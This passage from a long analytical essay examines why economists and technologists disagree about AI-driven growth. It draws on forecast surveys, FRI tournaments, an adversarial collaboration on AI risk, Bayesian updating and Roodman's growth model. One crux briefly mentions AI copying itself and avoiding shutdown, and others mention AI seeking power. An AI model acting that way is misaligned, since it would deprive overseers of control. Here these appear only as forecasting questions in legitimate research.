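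The two periods also miss most of the years in dispute. The first ends before the rapid scenario has fully arrived, and the second starts about fourteen years after it has. A boom in the 2030s that faded by 2045 would show up in neither. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its expert panel, LEAP, in February 2026. According to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took both surveys, LEAP's question covered growth over the whole period from 2030 to 2050. The median economist forecast 4% under rapid progress and the median superforecaster 3.4%, so the typical respondent doesn't seem to expect a boom between the two periods.

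### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) to find out where the disagreement lies. Two invented pairs of forecasters show how this works.

Anna and Ben disagree only about the pace of AI. Both expect growth of 4% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in each case. Anna gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%. If we pool their forecasts and draw growth rates from the pool at random, the results vary for three reasons:

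1. Neither is sure what growth will be within a scenario. This contributes 1² = 1.
2. Neither is sure which scenario will happen. The scenarios are two points apart, so Anna's doubt contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 2² = 0.96 and Ben's 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36, for an average of 0.66.
3. They disagree about the odds. Anna's overall forecast is therefore 2.8% and Ben's is 2.2%, each 0.3 points from their average. This contributes 0.3² = 0.09.

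The total is 1.75, and only 0.09 of it is disagreement.

Carla and Dev disagree only about effects. Both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If progress is rapid, Carla expects 3% growth and Dev expects 5%, so each forecast is one point from their average of 4%. Weighted by the 25% chance of rapid progress, their disagreement contributes 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. Their own uncertainty, calculated as before, contributes 1 within scenarios and 0.25 × 0.75 × 2² = 0.75 between scenarios, which brings the total to 2.

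Karger and colleagues did the same with real forecasts. Respondents had given low, middle and high figures, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set of three. They then used the curves to work out what each person's answers implied about a combined slow-or-moderate scenario.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Anna and Ben | Carla and Dev | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
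|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 57% | 50% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario happens | 38% | 37.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 12.5% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about which scenario happens | 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the variance in economists' 2030 growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the rest comes from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and hardly any from disagreement about which scenario will happen. AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern. The gap is wider in economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within a scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2%.

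Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them. Every group's median forecast of growth to 2030 is 2.4% or 2.5%. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' median for 2050 is 1.8 percentage points above the economists', but the middle half of the AI experts' answers spans almost seven points. At least a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% or more in that scenario, so some of them do share the technologists' view, though they are a minority.

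### How much the split can show

Some of the 16.1% is disagreement about things other than AI. About two-thirds of it, 10.5 points, comes from the slow-or-moderate scenario, where economists might disagree about immigration or trade wars. The other 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario. That is still almost twenty times the 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario will happen, so the main finding holds.

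Combining the slow and moderate scenarios creates a different problem, because it counts some disagreement about AI's abilities as disagreement about its effects. Economists disagree widely about how likely slow progress is, and the middle half of their answers runs from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so a rough calculation puts the misclassified disagreement at one or two per cent of total variance.

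A more important limitation is that disagreement about pace can't contribute much unless people expect pace to have a large effect on growth. In the example, Anna and Ben's disagreement contributes 0.09 because the scenarios are two points of growth apart, but it would contribute 9 if they were twenty points apart. The economists' shares imply that they expect growth to be only about one point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. If they expected it to be ten points higher, the same disagreement about probabilities would contribute about a hundred times as much, which is roughly twice what their disagreement about effects contributes now.

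### Why Cunningham concluded the opposite

In 2025, Cunningham wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. He thought the dispute was mainly about how fast AI's abilities will improve, and less about how fast people will adopt AI or how easily AI services can replace human ones.

Cunningham compared published forecasts that make very different assumptions about AI, from Acemoglu's that it will affect a small share of tasks to others' that it will do all work. Those assumptions are bound to explain much of the difference in forecast growth. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI, and the groups they surveyed typically expected modest growth under all three. Cunningham's explanation could therefore be right about why Acemoglu disagrees with an AI company's chief executive, and Karger and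 colleagues' about why economists disagree with one another.

Technologists may also have far stronger systems in mind than the rapid scenario describes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI may expect more than their rapid scenario covers. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* sees the main disagreement as whether superintelligence is plausible within a decade or so, and says that doubts about this are mainstream in economics and nearly everywhere else in academia.

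This can't be the whole explanation. Even in the rapid scenario, where robots can work in any factory and AI finishes years of research in months, the median economist expects the economy to grow by 3.5% a year.

But the scenarios only specify what AI can do in 2030, and respondents had to make their own assumptions about the next twenty years. Someone who thinks AI will stall in 2031 and someone who thinks it will keep improving until 2050 can both accept the rapid scenario and give very different growth forecasts. Their disagreement would be counted in the variance split as one about effects, although it is about AI's abilities after 2030.

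The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, for example, gave rapid progress a 49% chance, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%, and forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. After taking part in an earlier forecasting tournament, the blogger expected the other participants' forecasts to be lower, but was still shocked by how much lower they were.

The blogger's growth forecast would still be extraordinary if it used the superforecasters' average probabilities (12.6% for rapid progress and 45% for slow), because the blogger expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. In the survey's terms, this is a disagreement about effects. The blogger sees it as largely about what AI will be able to do after 2030, and suspects that many participants imagined AI progress stopping just before it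 would have led them to an unusual forecast.

Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, which would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The blogger agrees that differing assumptions about 2030 were probably too small to explain much, but objects that small differences have had time to grow by later years.

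The AI experts' forecasts give some support to the blogger's explanation. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 14% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 and 31% for 2050, as we would expect if their pictures of AI diverge after 2030. But distant forecasts leave more room for every kind of disagreement, and among economists the share rises only from 16% to 19%.

Two comparisons support Karger and colleagues. Economists who give the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice that in the main survey, but the overall growth forecast was the same for 2030 and only half a percentage point higher for 2050. The samples differ, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that persuading economists that AI will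 progress quickly wouldn't by itself change their growth forecasts much.

AI's abilities and effects may also become harder to separate as AI improves. Economists usually assume that the speed of adoption depends on companies, which take years to retrain staff and reorganise. The blogger expects AI to start new companies and do most of their work, which would make those delays much less relevant. Two people may therefore disagree about adoption because they disagree about whether AI will be able to run a company.

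Cunningham's own experience suggests that people can accept a scenario without thinking through what it means. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits that in two years of working on the economics of AI he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. He now thinks this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". This is partly a change of mind about effects, which is in tension with his earlier claim that the disagreement is not about the economics. It is only one person's account, though, and the economists in the survey spent hours on their answers.

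### Who took part, and what they saw

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After checking qualifications, they kept 121. They had invited a group of well-known economists that included every living Nobel laureate in the field, but only two of the 69 economists in the survey came from that group. Their list of people at AI companies had 2,209 names, including duplicates, and 30 of those people completed the survey. One blogger wonders whether the only employees willing to take time off work were those who saw the least impact from AI.

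To compensate for the low response rate, the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which barely changed the results. Weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between participants and those who refused. The researchers didn't weight the AI experts' answers at all, and they caution that those results describe only the participants. Nobody knows whether the AI company employees who didn't take part expect more or less growth than those who did.

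Respondents may also have anchored on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. Karger and colleagues mention over-anchoring as one possible reason why even the AI experts' forecasts were lower than those of some people in the industry, and the blogger makes the same complaint. But many economists explicitly gave past growth as a reason for their forecasts, so some of the anchoring is deliberate and might persist even if the display were redesigned.

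Some respondents seem to have struggled to estimate growth in an unfamiliar world. One economist, quoted by the blogger, entered 20% growth for a best case of "material utopia for all" but said the numbers become somewhat meaningless at that point.

Finally, the researchers capped growth at 10% in the pooled forecasts to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap makes sense for describing a typical economist. But Moll and Imas report that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, so it removes much of the difference between technologists' forecasts and everyone else's.

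### Do health forecasts follow the same pattern?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median answers to LEAP's June and July 2026 questions about the benefits of AI. American life expectancy is now 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 95 if progress is rapid.

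The ten-year difference builds up over a long period. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, and the forecast for rapid progress adds about 16 in the next 77. So even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median expert expects lives to lengthen only slightly faster than they did with post-war medicine, public health and prosperity. Experts also forecast a large change in growth, but one with a historical precedent.

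Forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria depend more on AI progress. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Some expected AI to help mainly by reducing poverty.

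Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly change with the pace of AI. The world average was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, and no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians but doesn't break down the variance, so it can't show whether experts disagree more about AI's abilities or its effects on health. The medians do show that disagreement about the pace of progress could matter for some forecasts. Suppose two people accept the medians and consider only the slow and rapid scenarios, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%. The first would expect about 1.5 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and a life expectancy of 86 in 2100, while the second would expect about 1.1 million deaths and a life expectancy of 90, but their forecasts of life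 satisfaction would be almost identical.

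## Why has debate not brought the two sides together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether debate brings the two sides closer, first with 169 people and then with 22 whom it recruited because they disagreed. Both times, the two sides finished about as far apart as they started. The economists and AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey filled in a questionnaire without having to argue with anyone who disagreed, so the survey doesn't show whether debate would have brought them closer.

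### Paying people to persuade each other

The institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to help participants agree as well as to collect their forecasts. Asterisk's essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or risks to humanity in general.

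Tournaments normally reward forecasts that come true, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had raised this problem a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). For long-range questions, the organisers therefore rewarded superforecasters and experts for predicting each other's answers. In theory, a superforecaster has to understand the experts' best arguments to do this well. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons. Over four months, forecasters discussed the questions in teams, revised their numbers and wrote up the main arguments on each side.

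One question about growth was whether, in some year by 2100, world output would exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, merely recovering from a slump wouldn't count.

According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster started at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. By the end, the superforecaster had dropped to 2.5% and the AI expert hadn't moved. The experts' probability went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. (The essay says twelve, which doesn't match its own figures.)

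*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives almost the same final medians. It also reports a survey the institute ran over the following months, in which more people answered the growth question, this time without prizes or teamwork. The survey also asked for the chance of crossing the same growth threshold by 2070.

| Group | Start of tournament, by 2100 | End of tournament, by 2100 | Later survey, by 2100 | Later survey, by 2070 |
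|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.75% | 3% | 3.8% |
| Experts of all kinds | – | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The AI experts' final figure of 25% in Hadshar's comparison comes from five people. The 23 AI experts who answered the later survey gave a median of 5%, only slightly above the superforecasters' 3%. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that AI experts expect explosive growth.

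The later survey, however, contains contradictory answers. Growth that crosses the threshold by 2070 has also crossed it by 2100, so the figures in the last column should not be higher than those beside them, but they are higher in every row. The medians would have been consistent if each person had answered consistently, so at least some respondents must have contradicted themselves. Their 5% may be as unreliable as the 25%. The figure for experts of all kinds is somewhat more reliable, and it is still three times the superforecasters' figure in the survey and seven times in the tournament.

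Doubts about whether AGI will arrive this century don't explain the gap. Forecasters also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts. Most superforecasters evidently thought the world could have AGI for years without its economy growing by 15% in any of them.

The months of discussion did bring the superforecasters closer together on when the first advanced AI system, as defined by a list of tests, would arrive. The spread of their estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts, only nine of whom answered, grew by 35%.

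### Two months with the other side's arguments

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, may not be long enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

The institute checked this in April and May 2023 through an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who hold opposing views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

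Over eight weeks, each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours reading, forecasting and arguing online or by video. By the end, both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. The median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. The sceptics' arguments don't account for much of that drop, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

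This is decent evidence against Alexander's explanation, although the worried side spent a median of only 31 hours, compared with the sceptics' 80. It is weaker evidence about growth, which the participants weren't debating. Someone can expect the economy to grow by 30% a year without any catastrophe, or expect a catastrophe before any boom. Debates about growth might go better, perhaps because the subject is less frightening, but nobody has run the same experiment on them.

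The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, didn't seem to be a strong crux.

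Debate failed to bring the two sides together partly because they wanted to know different things. The worried participants' best cruxes mostly concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, and were less impressed by theoretical arguments with many steps. Research that answered all of one side's questions might therefore not change the other side's views.

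Much of the disagreement disappears over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried side put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being.

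But the two sides expect very different timing. The worried side puts most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Disagreement about growth may be partly about timing too. Moll and Imas, for example, make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100. But timing can't explain every sceptic's view, since the tournament's superforecasters gave less than a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% at any time this century.

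### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

The August essay in Asterisk attributes the deadlock to weak arguments on both sides. It was published under the magazine's name, but its author is sceptical of explosive growth and mentions having debated the subject there in 2023. This suggests the author is the economist Matt Clancy, who debated Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*.

Weak evidence should leave a reasonable person close to their prior, the probability they held before seeing it. People's priors come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it directly about AI. Someone who has spent thirty years studying why new technologies disappoint will need a lot of persuading, and so will someone who has watched AI do one supposedly impossible thing after another.

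The essay acknowledges that blaming weak arguments risks circularity, because if "weak" just means "fails to persuade", then weakness can't explain the failure. So it examines the arguments themselves, starting with economic models. In a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth passes 20% and heads towards infinity under some assumptions, and continues as usual under others. Readers who find the first set of assumptions more plausible will expect explosive growth, but they probably expected it before they saw the model.

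How much should evidence move people with different priors? Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if fast growth is coming than if it isn't. One person might have a prior for fast growth of 25% and another a prior of 2.5%, roughly the two medians in the tournament. Their odds are 1 to 3 and 1 to 39. If both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first person's odds become 3 to 3, or 50%, and the second's become 3 to 39, or about 7%. The gap between them almost doubles, from 22.5 percentage points to 43, even though they read the same evidence in the same way.

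| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Person who started at 25% | Person who started at 2.5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ (evidence against fast growth) | 10% | 0.8% | 9 |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 25% | 2.5% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 11 | 79% | 22% | 57 |
| 100 | 97% | 72% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 96% | 3.5 |

The gap is widest at a ratio of about 11 and doesn't return to its starting size until the ratio reaches 117, which would take very strong evidence. Both people update on the evidence as they should, but the first person's odds remain exactly 13 times the second's throughout the table.

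Evidence against fast growth, by contrast, immediately brings the two percentages closer by pushing both towards zero. A few more years of 2% growth could therefore look like progress in the debate even if nobody had been persuaded. For the same reason, a widening gap doesn't prove that people have stopped listening.

The tournament's medians suggest, though, that different priors don't fully explain the disagreement. The superforecasters' median probability of fast growth fell from 5% to 2.75%, or from odds of 1 to 19 to about 1 to 35, so they treated what they had heard as evidence against fast growth, with a likelihood ratio of about a half. If the AI experts had read the discussion the same way, their median would have fallen from 25% to about 15%, but it didn't fall at all. The samples are small, and a group's median may not show how its individual members changed their views. Still,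 the two groups seem to have disagreed about what the arguments showed as well as having different priors.

Each side interprets new evidence according to its existing views about growth, then treats that interpretation as confirmation of those views. Suppose AI solves a famous mathematical problem and productivity growth stays the same. A technologist may see the solution as a sign of what is coming. An economist may give more weight to the unchanged productivity growth, seeing it as a sign that something other than intelligence is holding growth back.

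Others are more hopeful about specific arguments. Shenk's essay in AI Frontiers traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions that already generate testable predictions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the gap exists largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints on growth. Both could be right without contradicting the August essay. Knowing which assumption they disagree about helps, but people will still fall back on their priors while the data on it are thin.

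### Are they talking about different things?

The two sides may simply mean different things by AGI. Wording mattered in the tournament, as it did in the AI Impacts survey. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the later survey, Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Two people arguing about "AGI by 2060" could easily be using these two different standards.

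The tournament's growth question never mentions AI, so confusion about what "AI" means can't explain the different answers to it. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides used the same definition of powerful AI and gave it nearly the same probability, but they disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. Economists make similar arguments about growth.

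In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for misunderstandings of this kind in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to split each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. They then compared pairs of guests who reached opposite conclusions.

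The guests differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims about existential risk and jobs. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agree about what today's AI can do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will adjust on its own. They also disagree about values, such as how much disruption is worth accepting.

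Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people make in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. Their language models also had to infer many premises, because about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one that the speaker never stated. Even so, the result is consistent with that of the adversarial collaboration. Agreeing on definitions would make the debate clearer but probably wouldn't end it.

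### Incentives and company

People may also have little reason to change their minds. The tournament's researchers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), lean towards this explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking for confirmation and knew they wouldn't be embarrassed by the outcome for decades. They note that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those people also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

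This fits poorly with the August essay's account, in which people who barely change their views are behaving reasonably. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either account, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should also make extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. The overestimates are harder to explain away, since the tournament paid people to predict the other group's forecasts accurately. They could reflect wishful thinking or a lot of time spent with people who agree.

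Personal stakes could also keep people from changing their minds. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration points out that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is hard to give up. The commenter thinks the superforecasters had less to lose by admitting a mistake. That seems fair, but superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy to protect, and in their usual tournaments, forecasting that nothing dramatic will happen often scores well.

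Experts' views depend partly on what their peers think. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question about 2030 was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by then. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is mainly conformity. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something, and you would want to know what it was. But each side had different peers in mind. If everyone waits for their own peers to change their minds first, a group can keep the same view for a long time even though each member is being sensible.

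### Who agreed to take part

The choice of participants made agreement less likely. The researchers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and they found the worried ones through staff at Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a familiar subject. Anyone the usual arguments could easily persuade had probably changed their mind before the study began. The 22 participants came from those who remained, so their failure to agree is weak evidence of how a debate would affect an undecided economist.

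Selection explains the tournament's result less well, because the tournament included people with a wide range of views and there was still almost no movement between the groups.

The two sides may also differ in temperament. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more email, so the researchers wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. The study didn't measure personality, so these are only guesses.

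One commenter offered another explanation for the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments. Explaining how a break with the past would happen takes a longer argument than pointing to the past as a guide to the future. So the worried side's fondness for theory could result from its position rather than cause it. There is weak evidence for this in the podcast interviews, where pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. Technologists are in the same position when they argue about growth, because they predict a break with the past.

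### The same next few years, and then a split

Two of the best-known rival views of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for something in the near future that they strongly disagreed about, and were surprised to find nothing.

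They then published their points of agreement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of a job or research project, people move to another part, which becomes the new bottleneck. Industries hand over work slowly, as they come to trust AI systems and build what they need to use them.

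Both camps thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look much the same at the start of that year. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by then. They also agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because both camps had allowed for scores like this, they are about equally likely under either view and give neither camp much reason to change its mind.

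Both camps thought that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, but this already looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Whether they count as independent scientific discovery depends on whether mathematics is a science, how many of the results hold up and how much help the model had. If they do count, they somewhat favour the *AI 2027* camp, which came closer to expecting this.

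The two sides disagree about how AI will reach strong AGI. At the time of the article, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and they take seriously the possibility of nanofactories and swarms of solar collectors around the sun within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI by making today's models bigger. They think AI will have to learn from being used in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

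Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody did develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all", and their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful. So their dispute with *AI 2027* is mostly about what AI will be able to do and when. Moll and Imas, like most economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, instead doubt that even very capable AI would bring explosive growth. Proof that strong AGI was coming soon would probably change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, but many economists would still want to see its effect in the growth figures.

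## What can past growth and past technologies tell us?

People with very different priors about fast growth can each cite economic history in support. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, but world output has grown faster and faster over ten thousand years. If the rest of this century follows the American trend, growth will stay near 2% or drift down, whereas if it follows the world trend, growth will pass 30% a year within a few decades.

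### A hundred and fifty years at 2%

Davidson's report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, begins with US economic growth since 1870. GDP per person has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2% a year, and the only major interruption was the Great Depression. Growth at that rate makes people almost twenty times as rich over 150 years, so the inventions of the period clearly mattered. But none of them permanently raised the growth rate, so an economist who sees AI as another such invention has a decent reason to expect about 2% again.

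The line is less straight in England and Western Europe, though, and no simple theory explains why it should be straight at all. Population growth is the most plausible source of steady growth, since more people have more ideas. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), but income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Davidson found that most models produce constant growth only if some parameter takes one exact value, and that there is usually no reason why it should.

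Perhaps electricity and computers kept growth from falling. If so, the fact that they didn't raise it is only weak evidence about how powerful they were. Davidson thinks that without a breakthrough in AI, growth is more likely to slow this century than to stay at 2%, because population growth is slowing and new ideas are getting harder to find.

### Ten thousand years of speeding up

In Roodman's data, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% fairly soon.

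Roodman fitted a curve to the series. Without its random part and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *B* sets how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If *B* is zero, growth is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B*, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55.

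With that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. Infinitely many of these shrinking periods fit into about 63 years, so output passes every finite number within that time. This is what people mean when they say that such a curve predicts infinite output.

Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, using mathematics that economists developed for pricing stock options. He then looked for the values of *s*, *B* and the other parameters that made the observed series most probable, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), his plain-language account, describes one simulated world that takes off by 3000 BCE and others that still haven't by 5000 CE. When the simulations start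 from actual output in 2019, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a margin of error of 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year in which growth exceeds 30%, and the median was 2043.

Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops working before that date, because it leaves out things that matter more as growth speeds up. For example, in the equation, inventions spread around the world instantly. It also omits natural resources, and when Roodman added a stock of them that growth could exhaust, the simulated boom ended in collapse. He concludes that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that another large acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI.

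### What the recent slowdown does to the curve

Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were joking about the day, but the curve fit two thousand years of data well. Annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

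Roodman's median year of infinity has also moved, from 2031 when he stopped his series in 2000 to 2047 with nineteen more years of data. By a rough calculation, a smooth curve with his value of *B* that reaches infinity in 2047 has world output growing by more than 6% in 2019 and about 9% in 2026. Actual growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*).

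Roodman himself tested for this by fitting the model only to the data before a given year, simulating output up to that year, and checking where the real figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. If the model were correct, the real figures would be scattered between high and low, so it misses both the burst of growth in the industrial revolution and the steadier growth that followed.

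Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, people in the richer countries started having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. AI that could do people's work would restore it, because a growing economy could then build more AI workers.

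This makes sense of both records. But if the loop broke in 1880, we can't use a curve that assumes it never broke to predict when growth will take off again, so 2043 and 2047 no longer work as forecast dates. The prediction becomes conditional on AI replacing human labour, and harvest data from 1400 don't help us judge whether it will.

### Guesswork, and the case for steps

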